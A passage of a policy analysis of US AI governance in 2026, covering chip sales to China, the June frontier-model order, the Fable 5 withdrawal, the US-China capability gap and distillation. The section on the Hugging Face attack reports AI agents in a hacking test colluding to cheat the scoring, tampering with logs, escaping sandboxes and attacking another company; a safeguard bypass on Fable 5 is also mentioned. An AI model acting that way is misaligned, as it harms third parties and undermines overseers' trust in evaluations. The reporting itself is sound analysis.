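Critics of the sales reply that Chinese developers lack computing power more than anything else, and that the United States should not supply it. The 25% arrangement infuriated people who wanted to deny Chinese labs that computing power. Tatlow (2026), in *The Nvidia 'spy' was real, but China export controls are realer*, argues that the real scandal behind Huang's fall was that export controls were too weak.

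There is good evidence that Chinese AI companies were short of chips. They hurried to secure Nvidia capacity in November because they feared that Washington would restrict their remote use of it, according to The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). Their rush to rent foreign machines suggests that Chinese chips were not yet meeting their needs. It is harder to tell from this whether they lacked chips more than money, talent or data. Beijing also caused part of the shortage itself, as the stock in Hong Kong shows. It is uncertain how much a given number of chips affects the American lead, but the administration plainly thinks the effect is large enough to matter, or it would have had no reason to issue the November rule.

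Much of the disagreement is about what "winning" AI means. If it means that the world runs on American technology, then selling chips to Chinese companies is part of winning, and a safety test that delays a new model by a few weeks matters little, because customers do not change suppliers that quickly. If it means being first to build the most powerful models, then a delay of a few weeks could be serious, but so could selling Chinese companies hundreds of thousands of H200s. Trump's slogan, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", could have either meaning. He needs something like the second when he argues against guardrails and something like the first when he approves chip sales.

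Trump could hold both positions if he believed that guardrails would delay the United States far more than the chips would speed up China. That may be true, depending on the guardrail and the number of chips, but he has not made the comparison in public. Beijing's restrictions and Nvidia's halt kept sales much lower than his government had allowed.

On 16 November Trump gave a different reason for being lenient on chip exports. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had complained that the Commerce Department was late in restricting exports to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. "We're having a very good relationship with China right now," he said, and added that he understood both sides. Calm relations with a trading partner are a respectable aim, but if they can justify letting China have chips for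 a while longer, then staying ahead of China can be weighed against other aims, including safety, as Amodei and Altman were asking him to do.

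## How light was the light touch, and did cybersecurity fears change it?

When Trump claimed on 14 September to have all the power he needed over AI companies, he had been in office for almost twenty months and had written very few rules for them. He and his officials usually explained this by the need to win a race. But in the spring of 2026, AI models became good enough at breaking into computers to worry Washington. In June, the administration forced Anthropic to withdraw its two best models and asked OpenAI to hold back a new one.

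### The race in the official texts

In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an AI order that required frontier developers to share their safety test results with the federal government. Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, within hours of returning to office. *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026) says Trump counted the requirement among Biden's most "radical practices" and believed it threatened to slow innovation and hand the country's lead to China.

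Three days later, Trump signed a replacement that imposed no requirements on AI developers. Its stated policy was to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", and it gave his advisers 180 days to write a plan for doing so, but it did not mention China.

Vance took the same message to an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, where he told other governments that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". He didn't name China either, but he almost certainly meant it when he warned against cheap, subsidized technology from authoritarian regimes, giving surveillance cameras and 5G equipment as examples.

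The advisers' plan, *Winning the Race*, came out in July 2025. Its introduction begins by saying the United States is in "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and the plan recommends countering Chinese influence in international bodies. The plan is mostly about removing obstacles, but it also directs the government to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. The law and policy journal Just Security noted that some AI safety advocates gave the plan qualified support, probably partly because of those evaluations. The White House issued an order on AI exports the same month to secure "our continued technological dominance" and make other countries less dependent on AI from "our adversaries".

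States had begun to write their own rules. California, for instance, passed a law in 2025 that makes frontier developers disclose their safety procedures. On 11 December Trump signed an order against state AI laws, which the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) described as an attempt to ensure that the country "wins the AI race" by overriding or penalizing burdensome state regulation. Orrick's *5 Things to Know About Trump’s AI Executive Order* (2025) explains that the attorney general could sue states over AI laws that the Justice Department considered unconstitutional, and that the order tied some federal funding to what a state's AI laws contained.

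Trump had to weaken this order after an earlier draft leaked to the press and many members of Congress, including Republicans, objected. According to Morrison Foerster (2025), another law firm, the final version limited the federal legislation that Trump's advisers were to seek, while the draft had not. Even so, a policy of leaving AI companies alone had come to involve considerable federal pressure on the states.

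"Dominance" is a more demanding aim than staying ahead of China, because it always gives a country a reason to go faster, even when its lead is comfortable enough that it could be cautious and still stay ahead. This may be why Trump could boast of a large lead in September without concluding that there was time to spare.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the order of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was remarkably good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, a skill that can help defenders repair flaws or attackers break in. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic judged that no existing safeguards were good enough for a general release. It gave access to only a handful of organizations, which were to use the model for defense in a program called Project Glasswing.

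In June, Amodei cited the model in *Policy on the AI Exponential* as proof that AI had become a tool of "national strategic consequence", able to disrupt banks, critical infrastructure and national security. He wanted the United States to regulate frontier models roughly as it regulates aircraft. Qualified outsiders would have to test the largest models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and the automation of AI research, which could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed. Anthropic had previously asked mostly for transparency laws, because it thought detailed rules written too early would miss the real dangers.

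Trump's officials were also working on a response. In May the president refused to sign a draft order that would have let the government examine new models for 90 days before release. He signed a revised version on 2 June, without a livestream or public ceremony, according to the trade site PPC Land. BGR (2026), a Washington lobbying firm, identifies two notable changes from the draft, both in the section on frontier models. The main one cut the review period from 90 days to 30.

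*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the official text in the Federal Register, sets out the procedure. Agencies develop a classified set of tests for a model's hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. Public release may come later than release to those partners.

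All of this is voluntary, and Trump included a clause saying that nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models. Elsewhere in the order, he told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. This created no new crime, but it gives some support to his September boast of "tremendous CRIMINAL" power over the industry.

The order does not name China. It mentions "adversaries" once, as thieves of American intellectual property. Trump said the country led partly because "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", and he promised to enhance "our global AI dominance". He had also cited dominance in January 2025 as a reason to stop requiring companies to share test results, whereas this order invited them to let the government run the tests itself.

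The two presidents' schemes also targeted different dangers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a shift from safety, such as giving AI systems human values, to security, such as protecting those systems and the country from attack. It also notes that a voluntary scheme has gaps if a major developer stays out or if 30 days is too short to find a problem. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) similarly complained that Trump had built a framework for workable regulation but had not made any of it mandatory.

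In a social media post quoted by the law firm King & Spalding, the White House denied conducting oversight of AI models, arguing that "government overreach would have chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

### Eighteen days without Fable

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter ordering it to cut off access for all foreign nationals, in any country, including its own employees. The company couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone.

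The department was using export controls, which it also uses on chips. Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that it had never before enforced them to control access to an AI model, and he found the legal basis plausible but uncertain. The trained numbers that make up a model are a technology that someone could export. But a person abroad who uses Fable 5 never receives those numbers, and the law has not traditionally treated foreign use of American software over the internet as an export.

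The two sides also disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, speaking for the government, said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that made a "cyber weapon" usable. He said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the technique had turned up only a few minor weaknesses, all already known. The company argued that applying this standard to everyone would essentially stop new releases across the industry.

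The partner was Amazon, an investor in Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models could find the same weaknesses. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tried could do the same, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. If these results are right, withdrawing Fable 5 did not keep this ability from anyone, including China. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome of its tests, but the government published no evidence contradicting them.

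Anthropic then trained a filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also rejects harmless programming requests more often. The government let the company restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies on 26 June, then lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Both models were back the next day. In return, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models and computing power for testing them. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that the two weeks of work had given Fable "alignment" with American interests, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

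On 26 June OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but limited access to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Altman called this "bad news" and said that the government had requested the limit and that OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone. The administration cleared a broad launch about twelve days later.

Some observers suspected that security was a pretext for punishing Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and the Pentagon had designated it a "supply-chain risk" in response. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order as proof that he had been right to throw the company out. In Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, a commentator doubted that the government was seriously frightened of the model. But OpenAI also had to hold back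 its model, despite having no such quarrel with the administration. This suggests that officials were at least partly worried about what the models could do.

Others thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by exaggerating the danger. Yann LeCun, who used to lead AI research at Meta, blamed Amodei's "ridiculous fear mongering", and the policy analyst Adam Thierer said the company had invited far-reaching controls, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. The criticism has some merit, since a company that calls its product a threat to national security should expect national security officials to take an interest. But this only helps explain how the order came about, and Mythos could still be as dangerous as Anthropic said.

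Amodei asked for the government to have the power to block a release, and only days later it used such a power against him. He had also asked for outside testing and protection against favoritism, but the letter of 12 June came with neither.

Competition with China was now an argument against the administration's own policy. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that the administration's limits on Anthropic and OpenAI could slow American innovation and hand a victory to Chinese rivals. When the Commerce Department partly cleared Mythos 5, its spokesman, Benno Kass, said the department had worked to keep America the global leader in AI "while safeguarding our security", as Fortune (2026) reported. Supporters of guardrails make a similar argument, that a country can accept some delay for the sake of safety and still lead.

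However, ordering a company to stop offering a finished model is a different kind of restraint from pacing, because the company loses customers and revenue but can go on training the next model. The June order did affect research a little, because it cut foreign employees off from the models. Rozenshtein noted that these employees might include people needed to fix the problem, and that a lasting ban like this would make it hard for American companies to recruit the foreign talent they depend on.

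### The attack on Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing how well an experimental model could hack. It ran many copies of the model as agents, each in its own *sandbox*, an environment that is supposed to isolate a program. About 1,200 of the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, aiming to cheat on the test. Over six days, roughly 700 of them also attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Before the investigation, people had believed that only one or two agents were involved, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

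OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to check its findings. It also let in three researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices studying what the agents had done and why, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Both reports came out on 26 August.

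*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) found that within four hours the agents had a way of cheating that worked throughout the test. They then spent days working together to get the scoring system to accept it, and they tried to tamper with the logs. The outside researchers had six days, which is short for an investigation of this size, and OpenAI could remove information from their report before publication. They wrote that, except where they noted it, OpenAI had removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions.

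A skeptic can see little cause for alarm here, because the agents were pursuing a better score, showed no sign of aiming to hurt anyone and did little damage. On this view, OpenAI contained a hacking test poorly, and the remedy is better containment.

Amodei thought it would be a mistake to treat the incident as one company's failure. He wrote that similar but less serious incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. He worried that a swarm with the same motives and greater abilities could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, and he estimated that this could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Even without malice, agents pursuing only a high score could do this if seizing other people's computers helped them get it.

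The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether containment will improve as quickly as the agents do. The incident supports Amodei on one point, because hundreds of agents got out even though OpenAI knew it was testing a model's hacking skills, which is when a developer has most reason to be careful. It is much weaker evidence that the danger will grow as fast as he expects.

The incident also exposed a gap in the government's approach. The model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Under the June order, a developer can ask about a model still under development, but the period of government access is tied to a planned release. Export controls had been used to stop foreigners from using a model, and the attorney general's instructions concern people who use AI to commit crimes.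 None of these measures was designed for agents that attack another company during a developer's own tests. The embedded evaluators Amodei proposed in September would at least be on site already, whereas METR's staff arrived after the incident.

### Is it licensing?

The agencies finished designing the voluntary framework in early August, but the administration declined to publish it. Adam Conner, head of technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argued that month that the framework was voluntary in name only. On 13 October, he wrote in the legal publication *Lawfare* that the public still did not know which models the framework covered, who was allowed to read it, or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

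Conner makes his argument more fully in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He accepts that no single step created a licensing system, but argues that the government now sets standards for the most capable models, has a say in who gets them early, and influences when the public can have them. In his view, after what happened to Anthropic, a company that receives a polite request knows what may follow if it refuses. He considers Biden's requirements small by comparison.

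Conner thinks another administration might legitimately have acted against Mythos, and he wants Congress to let presidents restrict a model temporarily, with disclosure and review by the courts. He worries that a president acting in secret could favor a company in which his family had invested, or give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election. He does not claim that either has happened.

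People on the right made the same diagnosis. When Trump signed the June order, an author at the conservative-leaning Foundation for American Innovation predicted that the order's voluntary testing would become compulsory approval. By 26 June, in *What Should Be Done* (2026), he considered himself proved right.

The administration argues that it needs only targeted powers, and there is a decent case for this. A general licensing law would burden every developer, including those whose models are harmless. In June the government moved within days of a release, settled the matter in under three weeks and left no permanent rule. The administration can also say that OpenAI agreed to its request.

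"Licensing" overstates how settled the practice was. Anthropic released Fable 5 a week after Trump signed the order, and the government objected only afterward, so developers did not yet need permission. The evidence for a system comes mainly from the two interventions that June. But OpenAI showed the government its plans, limited its launch as requested and waited to be cleared. Anthropic, which had refused, promised to submit its most advanced models for testing in advance. For the few companies at the frontier, that is close to needing approval, even though no law requires it.

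"Light touch" therefore fairly describes how few rules the administration had written by mid-September, but it understates how much the administration intervened. Most AI companies were barely involved, but the leading developers faced a government that could shut down a product within hours, under standards they couldn't read in advance. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argues that the June order was less of a reversal than it seemed, because Trump has generally preferred broad personal discretion to ordinary rulemaking. His claim in September that a strong president is the only guardrail AI needs fits that reading well.

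Intervening case by case can be clumsy. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) blames the lack of a trusted, standard process for judging a model's risk, which leaves officials with blunt tools when a concern arises. Without such a process, they also depend on others to raise the concern. They learned about Fable 5 because Amazon researchers had been testing it, but outsiders can seldom test a prototype that never leaves the company.

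## How far ahead of China is the United States?

The United States leads China in AI, but Trump's claim that it leads "by a lot" is true only on some measures. In late 2026 the best public American models were roughly three to four months ahead of the best Chinese ones, though some earlier estimates reach eight months. The American lead in computing power is much larger, with about seven times as much as China. China leads in *open-weight models*, whose developers publish the numbers learned in training so that anyone can run or modify the models.

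*The US lead* usually means the gap in time. To estimate it, researchers give models the same *benchmarks* (standard sets of questions or tasks), take the best Chinese score and look up when an American model first reached it. A lag of four months means that China is where the United States was four months ago. China could take more or less than four months to reach today's American level, depending on how fast its developers progress.

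Benchmarks also measure only the models. Computing power and investment are better guides to what each country can build next. The use of AI across the economy is a better guide to who gains from it, since a country with the best models could get little out of them if its factories and offices did not use them.

### Turning points into months

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American. Up to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of 7 months, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months.

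The best score on the index had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. At that rate, a gap of 7 points is about six months.

The same calculation gives an estimate for the time of Trump's posts. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the best open-weight model five points behind the best closed one on 1 September 2026. The open-weight leader was almost certainly Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and the closed leader was American. At 14 points a year, a five-point gap is a little over four months. Mozilla got a similar figure, about 4.4 months, from METR's measurements of how long a task AI models can complete.

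Converting points into months is imprecise, though. Epoch AI found that in the first months of 2026 the best open-weight models were on average 8 points and four months behind, but at 14 points a year, 8 points would be almost seven months. The best score seems to have been rising faster than before, at roughly 24 points a year, and at that rate a five-point gap is only two and a half months. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, above the earlier trend, which also suggests a faster pace.

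The scores are uncertain too. Epoch gave Qwen3-Max, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Alibaba, a score of 145, with a range from about 140 to 153. At 14 points a year, that range equals almost a year of progress, so a difference of a month or two between estimates of the US lead means very little.

### The newest models

The most recent estimate, from 3 December, is in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which used a scale from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337, a level Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier.

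When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the lag was 64 days. Twenty-nine days later it was 93 days, although neither of the two models being compared had changed. A lag measured this way drops when a strong Chinese model comes out, then grows every day until the next one. It also depends on which date counts as the release. The lag was only 52 days if measured to 23 October, when Moonshot unveiled the model.

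Gaps measured in points swing just as much. Kimi K3.1 Pro overtook GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released only in September, on Artificial Analysis's separate Intelligence Index (Franzen, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, 2026). It would cut the gap between the best open-weight and closed models on that index from 12 points to 3 (佘, *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, 2026). By 4 December, after Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, it trailed the top closed models by 11 or 12 points (EconoTimes, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*, 2026).

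Trump made his boast when recent model releases favored the United States. 佘 writes that from late July, Chinese developers had released only smaller, cheaper models, while American companies released one flagship after another. People in China were asking whether the country's AI industry was finished.

Raschka's comparison leaves out closed Chinese models. Bloomberg reported in November that Alibaba had launched one, Qwen4-Max, without publishing its weights. Alibaba claimed the model rivals the best from Anthropic and OpenAI. A developer's claim about its own model is weak evidence, but if this one is right, the US lead is smaller than Raschka's figure.

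### Why the estimates differ

Some testers have found larger gaps. In April, before Kimi K3 came out, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), evaluated V4 Pro from DeepSeek, another leading Chinese developer, and put it about eight months behind the frontier. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. By that estimate, the US lead has shrunk by about a third.

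The choice of benchmark explains part of the disagreement. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, compared results from 17 benchmarks. Open-weight models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks but eight to ten months behind on the private ones, whose questions are secret. Developers can train on public questions, by accident or on purpose, so public scores may make the gap look smaller than it is.

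Developers also choose which results to publish. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July, it reported results on 35 benchmarks. K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Those results look close to parity, but British and American government testers then examined K3's hacking skills, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put it "significantly below" the most recent frontier models. Hacking was the ability that worried Washington most that year, so the government had reason to think its lead in that area was comfortable.

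The gap between American and Chinese models varies by task, which a single average doesn't show. In Mozilla's comparison, Kimi K3 ranked first at building the visible parts of websites and was level with GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of working in a computer's command line. Fable 5 was well ahead of Kimi K3 on professional office work. On a test of finding several facts scattered through a very long text, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 41%.

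High benchmark scores also do not guarantee useful work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch gave these two models, which top its index, and four others tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees. A lead of some months on benchmarks may correspond to a larger or smaller lead in office work.

All these comparisons also leave out models that companies haven't released to the public. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April, and OpenAI never meant to release the prototype mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. The true American lead could therefore be longer than the public one, though Chinese companies may be holding models back too. If AI is increasingly building its own successors,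 as Amodei says, the private models matter most.

### Chips, money and people

The strongest evidence that the United States leads China "by a lot" is its share of AI computing power, which developers need to train models, run experiments and serve customers. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72% of the AI computing power installed worldwide since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

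The advantage could also grow quickly. The computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that pace has held, more than half of the world's AI computing power was added in the past year, and a country that gets few of the new chips soon falls behind. But companies can also use chips located in other countries. Chinese companies have rented computing power abroad, and American data centers serve customers all over the world.

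The United States has seven times China's computing power, but its models are only a few months ahead. One reason may be that Chinese engineers get more out of each chip. Following may also be easier than leading, because a follower already knows what works and can learn from the leader's products. The effects of China's chip shortage may also take time to appear. All three explanations could be true, and the evidence does not yet show how much each one contributes.

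The United States is also well ahead in private investment, with $285.9 billion, and it produced 50 notable models to China's 30. These figures come from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, as reported in Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026). Private investment excludes Chinese state spending, and companies can get good results with less. According to the German broadcaster DW, Chinese companies responded to American chip restrictions by concentrating on open models built with "good enough" technology, and went from as much as five years behind to a few months.

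The same Stanford survey put the performance gap between the two countries' best models at just 2.7%, but a percentage difference in scores is hard to interpret. Caixin Global reported that figure in the same month that CAISI was testing the DeepSeek model it judged to be eight months behind. By Raschka's figures, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 8% lower than Fable 5.2 and was three months behind.

China publishes more AI research than the United States, and about 41% of the top papers are Chinese, according to Caixin Global. Paper counts probably understate American research, since companies at the frontier keep much of their best work secret. Still, China has enough good researchers that it does not depend entirely on copying.

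### How much does distillation explain?

In *distillation*, a developer puts many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the good answers, which lets developers that are behind catch up more cheaply. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to improve a model from Alibaba. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes this and several similar projects.

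A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because it gets repeated use out of one expensive query. It cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do, and developers still need advanced chips. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying on it too much could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. Distillation is common around the world and not illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to build competitors.

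The White House accused China of "industrial-scale" distillation campaigns in April. On 8 September, the day Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The three American security agencies wrote that these companies had extracted billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They described distillation as the core of the companies' strategy.

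American developers do not offer their models in China, so according to the advisory, the companies went through "transfer stations", a gray market of intermediaries that disguise where a request comes from. They bought premium subscriptions in bulk, shared them among teams and switched automatically to another route when one was blocked. The agencies advised American developers to look for such patterns, share what they learned and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers.

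The advisory gives detailed evidence that distillation happened on a large scale, but weaker evidence of how much the Chinese models gained from it, because it mostly lists which models each company used and for what. Its dates also cannot all be right, even allowing for the later versions of V3 that DeepSeek released. The agencies say that DeepSeek used a dozen American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But the list includes GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out that September, while R1 came out in January 2025.

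The claim about Kimi K3 is more important because that model narrowed the gap so much. The agencies say Moonshot took "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train it. Because of the Commerce Department's order, Fable 5 was available only from 9 to 12 June and again from 1 July. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, so it could have used Fable 5 for less than three weeks before then. Data from Fable 5 may have improved Kimi K3 in the last stages of training, but it is unlikely to account for most of what the model can do. The agencies say Moonshot had also used older American models since at least mid-2025.

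China rejected the accusations the next day. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, said some American firms had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning had not read the reports but credited China's progress to its "self-reliance and strength in science and technology", according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026).

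The ministry has a point that borrowing goes both ways. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that well-known American developers were building products on Chinese open models by July. But Moonshot and DeepSeek publish their models for others to build on, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI forbid what the six companies are accused of doing.

American officials had already raised the issue in July, at talks in Chengdu, China. The Chinese side said it was open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no firm commitment. An American official familiar with the talks told Reuters that Washington sees large-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. AsiaOne reports that two people familiar with the Chinese developers disagreed, calling distillation one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and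 model design. All three spoke anonymously, and each account favors the side it came from.

Events in the autumn partly tested whether Chinese developers depend on distillation. Anthropic and other American companies had strengthened their defenses against it, and when Chinese developers then went quiet, some people took this as proof that they could not progress without answers from American models. 佘 considers the later release of Kimi K3.1 Pro the clearest counterexample, and cites Moonshot's statement that Kimi K3's gains came mainly from original changes to the model's design. 佘 overstates the case, because Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3 and would have kept anything Kimi K3 had learned from Claude. It is also unclear how well the new defenses worked. But the release is evidence against the strongest American claim, that Chinese progress would stop without distillation.

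### Where China may be ahead

China's clearest lead is in open-weight models, where it is almost three months ahead of the United States by one measure. According to Raschka, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December, while China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind.

Mozilla found that seven of the ten most-used models in August on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, were Chinese-built and open-weight. OpenRouter's figures leave out everyone who uses ChatGPT or Claude directly, so they reflect the choices of developers looking for a good price more than the whole market. Even so, if winning in AI means that the world runs on American technology, a few months' lead in the best closed models is not enough to win.

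China may also have an advantage in manufacturing. Beijing is encouraging companies to use distillation to make small, cheap models for the country's factories, according to AsiaOne, and Stanford's survey put China ahead in robots. A factory that wants software to inspect parts needs a model that is reliable and cheap to run, so being a few months behind the frontier hardly matters.

China also generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States and has been adding capacity much faster. American data centers compete with households for power, which can become a political obstacle, as voters' anger over electricity bills showed. But China is short of advanced chips for now, and its extra electricity will help only to the extent that it can make, buy or rent chips to use it.

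## Would guardrails cost the United States its lead?

Most guardrails would shrink the US lead only a little, but some could shrink it a lot. Making companies report on their models, test them and admit auditors adds 1% or 2% to the cost of training, by one rough estimate. Making companies wait before they use each new model in their research could delay them by months, and the US lead in models is only a few months. Whether the United States would keep its lead under such a rule depends on how much China copies from American models, how many chips it can get and whether it would slow down too.

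### The case that they would

Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agreed with Trump that whoever wins AI wins. He saw two ways to win, owning the open-weight models that everyone else builds on or reaching superintelligence first, and thought Amodei's plan threatened both.

Leavy makes a good point about open-weight models. Guardrails often depend on someone keeping control of a model and withdrawing it if something goes wrong, but nobody can withdraw a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Strict rules could therefore stop American companies from publishing their best models, in a field where China already leads. According to Leavy, people downloaded Alibaba's Qwen three billion times in six months. A rule could exempt weaker models, but that wouldn't help a company publish a leading model, which Leavy thinks the country needs.

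The argument about superintelligence depends on AI speeding up AI research. Suppose one developer is a month ahead of another when its AI becomes good enough to double the pace of its research. Over the next month it does what used to take two months, while its rival does one month's work. The rival is still only a month behind, but the gap between their models' capabilities has doubled. If the pace keeps doubling, a lead of a few months could become overwhelming, and so could the harm from losing it.

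This is awkward for Amodei, because he believes AI is already speeding up AI research. He used to accept the conclusion too. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, he called the argument that China would jump ahead if America slowed down "absolutely correct". *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA* (Puel, 2026) reports that as late as January 2026 he thought slowing down was basically impossible because autocracies would carry on.

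An agreement with China would also be hard to verify. Satellites can spot a large data center, but they cannot show whether its computers are training a new model or answering customers' questions. American companies with outside evaluators on site would find it much harder to cheat than Chinese companies without them.

Finally, David Sacks said in June that the United States was only six to nine months ahead and could lose that lead by overregulating, according to Moriarty (2026), in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. Rules tend to grow, and Amodei's own proposals have grown quickly. In September he asked for evaluators and coordination, and by the end of November he wanted a law with mandatory testing and a waiting period that an agency could lengthen substantially. A day later, a group that broadly supports him asked for a longer waiting period.

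Sacks wanted to leave safety to the developers. He told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported that he preferred product liability, under which companies pay for the harm they cause, to government approval. Liability suits someone worried about China because no official can delay a model's release. But it deters a company only up to the amount the company can pay, and the swarm of agents that Amodei fears could do more damage than that. Liability also couldn't be enforced after the extinction that Evan Hubinger fears.

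### Amodei's three steps and his answer on China

Amodei claimed that companies could pace AI together "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead". He said the three steps of his plan need not come strictly in order.

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives an outside team, such as METR, roughly the access its own employees have. The team checks that the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents and helps assess both finished models and the way the company trains them. Amodei compares this to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Anthropic committed to it alone and asked governments to require it of the others.
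2. **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Amodei says that some of this would be legally difficult without government support. He probably has competition law in mind, because rivals who agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel.
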